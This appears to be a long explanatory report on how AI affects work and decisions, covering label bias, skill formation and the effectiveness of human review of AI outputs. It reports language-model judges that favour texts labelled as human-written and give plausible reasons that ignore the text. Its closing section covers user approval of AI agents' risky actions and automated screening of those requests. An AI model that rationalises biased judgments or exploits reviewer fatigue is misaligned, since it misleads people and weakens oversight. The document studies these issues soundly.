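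Some of the evidence, such as the duller colours, suggests prejudice. In the four experiments in *Defending humankind*, 1,708 people found the same artwork less creative and less awe-inspiring when it was labelled as AI-made. In one experiment, the lower ratings came entirely from participants who believed strongly that only humans can be creative, according to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*. This may be bias, but it could also be consistency, since someone with that belief should rate a machine's painting as less creative. If she is wrong, her mistake is in the belief, and the way to correct it is through arguments about creativity.

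The explanation that people use the label to infer quality is most plausible for decisions. The woman can't see how often a system overlooks a page, so she can reasonably rely on what she knows about such systems. People who doubted the AI judge's accuracy were doing something similar. The explanation is weaker for a short story because the reader has the whole text, though she might still use the author's identity to decide whether an odd phrase is deliberate. The articles praising AI's abilities also didn't reduce the penalty, as they should have if people used the label mainly as a clue to quality.

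The results of the sympathy experiments are best explained by people responding to real value. People hardly cared who had understood a situation, but they did care who had shared the feeling or expressed concern. General hostility to machines would have lowered the ratings of all three kinds of message. De Rooij's meta-analysis similarly found a larger effect on meaning than on colour. People seem to mind about authorship mostly where there is an argument that it matters.

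People who prefer human work only in some cases may be mistaken in just those cases, for example by overestimating how much a stranger on the internet cares. The experiments also can't separate the value of a person's concern from the value of believing in it, because the researchers produced the higher ratings with a false label. The son who treasures a machine's letter under the colleague's name would rate it highly too, but that rating doesn't show how he would react to finding out. If he felt that he had lost something, and not merely that he had been lied to, his reaction would be better evidence for final value than any earlier rating.

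All 13 language models in Haverals and Martin's experiment showed a stronger label effect than people did. The effect persisted when the labels read only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when the AI text was labelled as the work of "an award-winning AI". In a second experiment, 14 models judged texts written by all 14, and the effect was 25.8 points. The models were those available by mid-2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

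The models' explanations also changed with the labels. With correct labels, the models praised the heavy phonetic spelling in the translator's Cockney passage as authentic and dismissed GPT-4's version as standard English with some slang. With the labels swapped, one model called the translator's spelling "nearly incomprehensible", and others found GPT-4's version more natural. The models chose GPT-4's passage in 9 of 39 runs with correct labels and in 35 of 39 with swapped labels.

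The models' preference doesn't show that the human one is mere prejudice, even though a model can't lose a father or benefit from sympathy. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models picked up the preference from human writing, which contains both prejudices and good reasons. A model trained on that writing could repeat a well-founded preference without having the grounds for it, much as a child can repeat that smoking is bad for you. For the same reason, the models' agreement adds no independent support for the human preference. But the models' responses do show that a judge can apply the preference and give plausible reasons each time without responding to anything in the text. Haverals and Martin didn't ask their human participants for reasons, so nobody knows whether people would have done the same.

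If a publisher or an employer uses a language model to sort submissions and tells it which ones involved AI, the model may penalise those submissions more heavily than a human reader would. People who admit to using AI would then do worse than people who hide it.

Even strong evidence that people prefer human judges or letters written by humans would not settle whether anyone ought to have them. Some patients have asked for a doctor of their own race, and hospitals don't treat the number of such requests as a reason to grant them. The son doesn't have to justify wanting to hear from people who knew his father. But giving the woman a human caseworker would use public money and make other claimants wait longer, so the office can fairly ask her what a caseworker would add. If she says a caseworker would have noticed page two, the office can test that by giving caseworkers files in which the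 system has overlooked a page.

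## Studies of what doing the work teaches the worker and tells other people

If the office runs that test and its caseworkers do notice page two, it is probably because they have read thousands of files. A caseworker who decides a claim gets a little better at deciding the next one, and her manager learns something about how good she is. If a system makes the same decision, the woman gets the same letter, but no caseworker gets the practice and the manager learns nothing about his staff.

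### Practising with AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school, run over four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Some classes practised with books and notes, some with a plain chat window to GPT-4, and others with "GPT Tutor", a version of GPT-4 that had the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to offer hints without revealing the answer. The school places pupils in ordinary classes at random, so the groups should have been similar at the start.

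The marks below come from the preprint *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Each mark in the last two rows is the average for the pupils who used books plus the tool's estimated effect.

| Practised with | Practice mark (out of 100) | Exam mark without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

With plain GPT-4, pupils did 48% better in practice and 17% worse in the exam. The exam loss is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but each session had only one practice period. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice marks and made no detectable difference in the exam.

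The pupils' most common message to plain GPT-4 was "What is the answer?" When the researchers sent this message themselves, GPT-4 gave the right answer only 51% of the time, but its faulty reasoning on a practice problem had no detectable effect on how pupils did on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues therefore think the main trouble was that pupils used GPT-4 as a crutch, in which case a more accurate model wouldn't have helped much. The pupils with plain GPT-4 didn't think they had learned less.

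Adults at work show a similar pattern. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. (The paper gives this as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15%.) If you picked one programmer from each group at random, the one who had worked without AI would have the higher score about 70% of the time. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, though everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without AI did not. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors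 in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. People need the same skills to check code that an AI system wrote. Both researchers did the work at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so they had no commercial reason to want this result.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four programmers who just pasted in its code took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Two others who also had it write the code, but then asked questions about it, took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Four who kept asking it to find and fix their errors were the slowest and scored only 24%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions might have done well anyway.

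AI can also improve learning. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to practise maths with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Only the people with ChatGPT's help learned significantly more than those with none. The difference between the ChatGPT and tutor groups wasn't significant, so the study doesn't show that ChatGPT's help was better. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) also attributes the benefit of AI mentoring for disadvantaged students to the system's design, which let it discuss strategy with students but not supply answers.

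The models in these experiments are old, but newer ones may not change the results much. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026) found no detectable difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in their effect on learning, perhaps because most teaching tasks didn't need the better model. A bigger limitation is that participants took the exams and quizzes immediately after practicing, so nobody knows how much of the gap would remain a month later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) adds that AI companies' usage data cover far more people than any experiment but record only what people do with AI. It concludes that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

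### Losing a skill

Experienced people might also lose skills. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. That difference amounts to 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma for every 1,000 examined without AI.

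A comparison of this kind can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation, longer-term trends and changes in the mix of patients. For example, if staff tended to use the AI for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas. The drop persisted after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, but researchers can only adjust for factors they have data on. A comparison with similar centres that didn't use AI over the same six months would have been much better.

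A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after they lost it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

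Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results are compatible, because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If so, the Polish doctors may have got into a habit of waiting for the marker, which may wear off. But the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 23% (a fall) to roughly 31% (a rise), so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one is possible. The less experienced doctors also had about 17 months' more practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss.

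*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports that doctors who trained with AI did better later when working independently, though the study included only six doctors. The evidence that AI can get in the way of learning comes from randomised experiments, so it is stronger than the evidence that AI takes away existing skills. For the benefits office, this makes new caseworkers the bigger worry. An experienced caseworker has already learned to recognise a badly written medical report, but a recruit who only approves the system's drafts may never learn to.

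### What a cover letter used to show

Work also gives other people evidence about the worker. Economists call something a signal if able people can produce it more easily than others can, so that producing it is evidence of ability. Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973. A cover letter tailored to a particular job is a good example. The employer has little use for the letter itself, but writing it takes time and some understanding of the job.

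Suppose that half of 100 applicants are strong, and that 80% of the strong applicants and 20% of the weak ones send a tailored letter. The employer receives 40 tailored letters from strong applicants and 10 from weak ones, so a tailored letter raises the chance that its sender is strong from 50% to 80%:

P(strong | letter) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

An applicant who sends no such letter has only a 20% chance of being strong. Now a language model lets everybody produce a tailored letter in seconds. The employer gets 50 letters from strong applicants and 50 from weak ones, so an applicant who sends one has a 50% chance of being strong, the same as before the employer saw the letter. The letters may be as good as before, or better, but they no longer help the employer choose. If only the weak applicants use the model, 50 of the 90 tailored letters come from weak applicants,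 so sending one becomes a slightly bad sign.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this change on Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for one-off jobs with a price and a short proposal. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a programmer's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by $26. (Most bids were between $30 and $250.) Better-tailored proposals took more effort, and that effort predicted whether the programmer would complete the job successfully. After language models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored proposal, and tailoring no longer predicted successful completion. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

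To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from data that predate language models and removed the proposals from it. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of programmers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers had little other evidence of ability, because a programmer's reputation on the site and other visible details explained only about 3% of the variation in it. Able programmers also tended to have higher costs, so they won fewer jobs when employers chose on price alone.

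These figures come from a simulated market. The simulation is rather pessimistic because its employers had no way to replace the lost signal, whereas real employers can set a test or pay for a small trial job. The overall loss was only about 1% of the market's total benefit to workers and employers, partly because nobody had to spend time on proposals any more, but the able programmers who lost work were still worse off.

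A test result is less reliable evidence of a person's skill when the test is poorly supervised. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after a stricter warning. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and record participants' screens. A teacher who sets an essay as homework has the same problem, as does the son who received a condolence letter without seeing anyone write it.

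### Proofs that nobody has understood

Mathematical work can be correct even if nobody learned anything from producing it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results from across mathematics. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average selected result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

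Suppose a mathematician and an AI model write the same correct proof, word for word. If the mathematician writes it, at least one person understands why the theorem is true, but if the model writes it, there may be no one who does. Because the mathematician understands the proof, she can tell a student which step is difficult, and she may see that the method would work on another problem.

People can find out that a proof is correct without understanding it. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release had a Lean version. Somebody still has to check that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about, because Lean will also accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem. Lean also can't show whether a result is new or important.

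A proof that has passed this check is already useful, because mathematicians can stop looking for a counterexample and rely on the theorem in their own proofs. If the theorem is that a certain method of scheduling trains always finds the best timetable, a railway can use the method immediately. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, which OpenAI shared in May 2026, has already inspired further work.

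Mathematicians usually want more than that from a proof. In The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), Jordana Cepelewicz, maths editor at Quanta Magazine, says that people pose many problems because they are "interesting journeys" that lead mathematicians to new tools and questions. AI models, she says, "just skip to the end". Some of OpenAI's papers are also very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague of the writer looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

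However, people can still work through a proof after an AI has produced it. Scientific American reports that when experts did this with a proof by OpenAI's Astra model, they traced its key step to ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The experts learned where the idea came from and that it was simpler than it looked, which they could not have learned from an automatic check. Most of a correct proof's value to mathematicians therefore depends on somebody coming to understand it.

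There may be too few translators, because reading and explaining 372 groups of results takes a lot of expert time, and people become experts largely by solving problems themselves. The Week describes fears of a "lost generation" who won't be attracted to mathematics, and says some researchers have stopped stating open conjectures in their papers in case AI companies' bots collect them. Terence Tao is more hopeful. Willison (2026) quotes IEEE Spectrum on Tao's idea of "big mathematics", in which people would do the creative parts of large projects and AI would do most of the technical work. But if today's creative mathematicians learned their trade through technical work, their successors will need another way to learn it.

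Some of the regret is about achievement rather than understanding. Quanta Magazine describes a mathematician named van Doorn who decided to finish his projects while he was still better than AI, because he wanted them to be his. He could understand a result by reading somebody else's proof, but the proof would not be his own achievement.

### The calculator reply

Calculators also took away a skill, long division, and few people regret losing it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) lists writing, print, the calculator and the search engine as inventions that changed how people think. Shen and Tamkin mention accounting software, which freed accountants from calculation so they could look for better tax strategies. On this view, the programmers who scored badly on the quiz had not learned something they no longer needed.

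The reply holds when the machine is reliable and the lost skill isn't needed for anything else. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, whereas GPT-4 was wrong about half the time in the Turkish classrooms. Current models are much better at school maths, so this difference has shrunk. The other condition is harder to meet. An accountant can plan a client's taxes without being quick at long division, but a programmer who now checks an AI system's code instead of writing it still needs to spot errors, the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

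It also matters how people use the machine. GPT Tutor avoided nearly all of the harm that plain GPT-4 did in the exam, without any change to the underlying model. Aviation has a similar precedent, since the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they could still fly safely when it failed, as Bastani and colleagues point out. The benefits office could have new caseworkers decide every fifth claim before they see what the system decided. The caseworkers would get practice, and the manager would see how good they were. This would cost time, and an office that bought the system to save money might drop the arrangement as soon as it fell behind. (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that hardly anyone has studied systematically what repeated delegation to AI does to people's ability to think a decision through.)

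### Which losses would last

Most of these losses matter only because they affect later work, so they would stop mattering if AI reliably did that work too. If every colonoscopy had AI that missed nothing, it wouldn't matter to patients whether their doctor could find an adenoma unaided. Nobody would need to know which programmers were good if AI did all the programming. Mathematicians want to understand a proof partly so that they can prove the next theorem, but a model might prove that one too.

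The condition is hard to meet, because the later work includes noticing when the AI is wrong, and a second model may well make the same mistakes as the first. Lost skills also take time to rebuild. If a hospital stops training doctors to find adenomas unaided because it expects perfect AI in five years, it can't quickly regain that skill if the AI turns out to have a weakness. The same is true of the office and its caseworkers. This is a reason to keep enough people in practice until there is good evidence that the replacement works, and the reason gets weaker as that evidence improves.

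Understanding can be valuable for its own sake. A pupil who never sees why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has missed something, even if she never has to calculate an angle, and an AI system can't understand it for her. It could teach her the proof, though, and she might understand it just as well as if she had found it herself.

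## Experiments and field studies on whether human reviewers improve AI decisions

If the benefits office keeps its caseworkers in practice, it can have them review the system's decisions to catch mistakes. But reviewers can also overrule correct decisions. Whether they improve the results depends on how often they do each, and people who call for a human in the loop usually mention only the mistakes reviewers catch.

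### The arithmetic of review

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to award a benefit. Let e be the share of decisions that the system gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overrides. With only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so the share of wrong decisions after review is

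e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

This is lower than e only if c × e is greater than f × (1 − e).

Suppose the system decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 of them (5%) wrong. The reviewer catches 40% of these errors, or 20. If she also overrides 3% of the 950 correct decisions, she creates 28.5 new errors on average, and the total rises from 50 to 58.5. If she overrides only 1% of them, she creates 9.5, and the total falls to 39.5. The break-even point is about 2.1%. A manager watching two such reviewers would struggle to tell which one was doing harm, since both catch the same number of errors and approve more than 95% of the system's decisions.

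A more accurate system is harder to improve. The reviewer in this table always catches 40% of errors and overrides 1% of correct decisions.

| System's error rate | Errors in 1,000 decisions without review | Errors with review | How many times likelier she must be to override a wrong decision than a right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 128 | 4 |
| 5% | 50 | 39.5 | 19 |
| 1% | 10 | 15.9 | 99 |
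| 0.1% | 1 | 10.6 | 999 |

She is 40 times more likely to override a wrong decision than a right one. Her overrides therefore fix more errors than they introduce when the system is wrong on one claim in 20, but introduce more than they fix when it is wrong on one in 100. The table probably overstates how well she would do with the better system, because a better system usually makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining errors are harder to spot, and it is difficult to stay alert for rare errors.

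A high catch rate can be misleading. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong, and a caseworker ignores it and decides every claim afresh. If she is right 90% of the time, whether or not the system was, she catches 45 of the 50 errors but also overrides 95 correct decisions. With the 5 errors she missed, that makes 100 errors, twice as many as before.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they may not be. If the 1,000 decisions are all refusals, the reviewer who overrides 3% of the correct ones gives 20 people the benefit they should have had and pays 28.5 people who don't qualify. If wrongly refusing a disabled person is at least one and a half times as bad as wrongly paying somebody, her work is worthwhile even though it increases the number of errors.

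### When people and AI do better together

Few experiments report c and f. Most compare the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

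On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If accuracy were all that mattered, using only the better of the two would have given better results on average.

The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 below the AI's alone. One experiment found both patterns using the same procedure for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good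 at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for judging whether the AI is right to call a review fake.

This is awkward for the benefits office, because offices tend to buy a system when they think it will outperform their staff. The results also depended on the kind of task. Human-AI combinations showed losses on decisions, where people chose from fixed options (−0.27), and seemed to show gains on tasks such as writing (+0.19), although only 34 results came from such tasks and the gain could be chance.

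The comparison is somewhat harsh on human-AI combinations because it measures them against whichever scored higher alone, the person or the AI. An office doesn't know beforehand whether its staff or its system will do better, and picking the higher of two noisy scores afterwards slightly overstates how well the winner performs. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision, which is close to what a reviewer does. But many of the participants were paid online workers or students, who had less training than a caseworker and less reason to care.

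The pattern also holds for newer models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two, by 0.35. The two sets of experiments cover different tasks and their confidence intervals overlap, so they don't establish that combinations have done worse since 2024. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

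AI agents searched for the papers in the newer analysis, read them and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and used an agent based on another company's models to check more. They admit that the two sets of models could make similar errors. The close match with the earlier analysis, which people did by hand, is somewhat reassuring.

### Doctors and language models

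Medicine has some of the best experiments, because researchers can randomly assign doctors to work with or without a model and mark their answers against an agreed standard. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors written descriptions of patients. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

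The doctors with GPT-4 would have done better by copying its answers. But when GPT-4 worked alone, the researchers wrote its instructions, presumably better than a doctor who had rarely used a chatbot would have. Someone had also already examined each patient and written down the relevant findings, which is a large part of a doctor's job. The result is better evidence that the doctors used good advice badly than that a hospital could do without them.

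In a second trial by many of the same researchers (*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 2025), 92 doctors answered questions about what to do next for a patient, such as whether to start a treatment. This time, the doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so the extra thinking time may explain some of the gain.

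Unlike the researchers in the previous two trials, Qazi and colleagues (2025) altered the AI's advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Their 44 doctors in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Half received sound advice from ChatGPT on six cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. Average scores were about 85% with sound advice and 73% with the errors. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the 12-point gap may have arisen because doctors lost good advice, not because bad advice misled them. Even so, the doctors didn't reliably ignore the errors, although they were free to and had learned that such errors occur.

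### What makes reviewers follow a wrong answer

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of automation bias in its survey of earlier research. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a caseworker approves the woman's refusal with page two open in front of her. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Pilots in highly automated cockpits are the standard example.

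People can also trust a machine too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a system after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the person. In the formula, automation bias lowers c and algorithm aversion raises f. Warning reviewers about one can easily cause the other.

According to research surveyed by De-Arteaga and colleagues, people rely on the machine more when they are short of time or the task is complicated, and less when they know they will have to account for their decisions to others. The caseworker with 72 seconds per file is short of time and has a complicated task. Whether she is also accountable depends on which decisions her office asks her to explain. If she overrides a refusal and the claimant turns out not to qualify, her manager may ask why she overruled the computer, but nobody asks why she agreed with it. This gives her a reason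 to approve refusals she doubts, and training her to spot errors won't remove it.

The evidence that explanations help people review AI recommendations is disappointing. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong, and one in which showing people how a model worked made them worse at noticing its mistakes. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, reports that people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and repeated use. Yet the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it came with explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no effect. These results may be compatible. If explanations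 mainly persuade people to follow the system, they will raise people's scores when the system is usually right but won't help reviewers with the cases they are there to catch, where the system is wrong.

Green notes that having people commit to a preliminary decision before they see the system's seems to help. However, this takes about as long as deciding without a system. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

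A better AI can make its human reviewers less accurate. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had professional recruiters assess job applications with AI advice of differing quality. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent longer on each application, and the experienced ones learned to work with it and improved. Recruiters with the stronger AI tended to accept its choice and judged the applications less accurately. Dell'Acqua concludes that the best joint performance may require a weaker AI. A benefits office that upgrades its software therefore can't assume that its reviewers will stay as accurate as before.

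### Reviewers and a discriminatory system

Many laws rely on human reviewers to stop discrimination in particular. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers do so, using 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to "hire" or lend to. They earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

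One group decided without AI. A second received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third received them from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. Participants with the generic AI were told that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how much each characteristic had counted.

They followed both systems to the same degree, which was not very far. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. (The fair AI didn't remove the preference for one nationality over another.)

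Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because participants rejected so much of the advice. That description is fair but incomplete, and the frequent rejections make the result more worrying. Anyone who judged the oversight by its override rate would have called it vigorous, yet the system's bias still affected the decisions.

However, following either AI would have earned most participants more money than their own choices did, so they had a financial incentive to follow the discriminatory one. Employers may create the same incentive, and in interviews afterwards the professionals said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing such guidance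 and showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, but the experiment didn't test either measure.

### Bail judges

Experienced officials might do better with real cases than experiment participants do with arithmetic. The largest test of this possibility examined bail decisions in one large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm there scores how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again and recommends release or detention, but the judge decides. By law, the judge may consider only the risk of such misconduct, so researchers can assess her decisions against that standard.

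Decisions to release or detain defendants are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a court that assigns cases to judges roughly at random, so every judge sees similar defendants, but some release far more of them than others. By tracking how misconduct changes from strict judges to lenient ones, the researchers estimated how much there would be if everyone below a given risk score were released. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, so that leniency alone would not count against her. If she released 70% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest scores.

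The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by overriding at random. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, the sample had only 62 judges, so the 10% who beat the algorithm were about six people.

The six or so more successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues, for defendants with similar scores, and had similar politics and years of experience. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They stood out in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and money, while the less successful judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. The less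 successful judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, and misconduct didn't fall.

A court that wanted fewer mistakes could let only its best judges override the algorithm. Identifying those judges would take years of cases, because little besides their results distinguishes them. The court would also have to tell the other 56 judges that they could no longer override the algorithm, which may be why no court seems to have tried this.

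Studies of other professions found similar results. Angelova and colleagues cite one in which hiring managers who often overrode a test hired worse staff. They also cite an experiment in which AI predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when the radiologists also had information about the patient's background.

However, a judge who departs from a score may be considering something other than prediction. In Virginia, a sentencing tool would have lengthened sentences for young people because they are more likely to reoffend. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes how judges there systematically departed from the tool, which prevented some of the harm and some of the benefit. Many people think youth is a reason for leniency, so a higher error rate would not show that those judges decided badly. But the same freedom did damage in Kentucky, where judges ignored recommendations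 of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and a reform meant to reduce detention widened the racial gap.

### Screeners who caught faulty scores

The best evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there answer a hotline for reports that a child may be in danger, and decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given each call a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the county's records about the family. If the score for the risk that a child will be taken from the home is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

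For some time the tool misread certain records as zero, so some of the scores on screen were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores for 11,802 calls and compared them with what the workers did.

Workers often acted as if they had seen the right score. Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigations suggest that they chose well, since social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Scores that were too high influenced workers more. They investigated 57% of the calls that the fault had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, only slightly less than the 66% for all calls with that mark.

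The workers did take the tool into account. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have counted as high-risk, and afterwards they investigated 71%. This matters because if they had ignored the tool and carried on as before, their decisions would also have matched the true risk better than a faulty score, without their having caught any errors. They seem to have used the score as one piece of evidence and given it less weight when the rest of the file disagreed.

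De-Arteaga and colleagues think several things helped. Workers could still open the county's records and see the entries the tool had misread. They had heard the call, which was not part of the tool's data. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and it is an open question whether people who started afterwards would do as well. The tool displayed only a number. If it had also listed the records behind the score, a worker might have noticed the zeros, or might have trusted the list and never opened the file.

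The findings on the screeners and the bail judges conflict less than they seem to. The bail algorithm was working properly, so most of the judges' overrides had no error to correct, whereas the screeners were overriding scores that clearly disagreed with records they could easily check.

### Approving what an AI agent asks to do

Human reviewers increasingly check an AI's actions rather than its recommendations. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, for instance by editing files and running commands on a programmer's computer. Many agents ask permission before a risky step. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 93% of these requests.

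The 93% approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are rubber-stamping. If 93% of the requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 93%. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous, and the user turns down 70. The approval rate would be the same whether those 70 included all five dangerous requests or none. A better measure is the share of dangerous requests that people approve, but measuring it requires planting some dangerous requests. Still, a person who approves 13 requests for every one they turn down is working in conditions that encourage automation bias, and Anthropic gives fatigue from repeated approvals as a reason for having a second AI system screen the requests.

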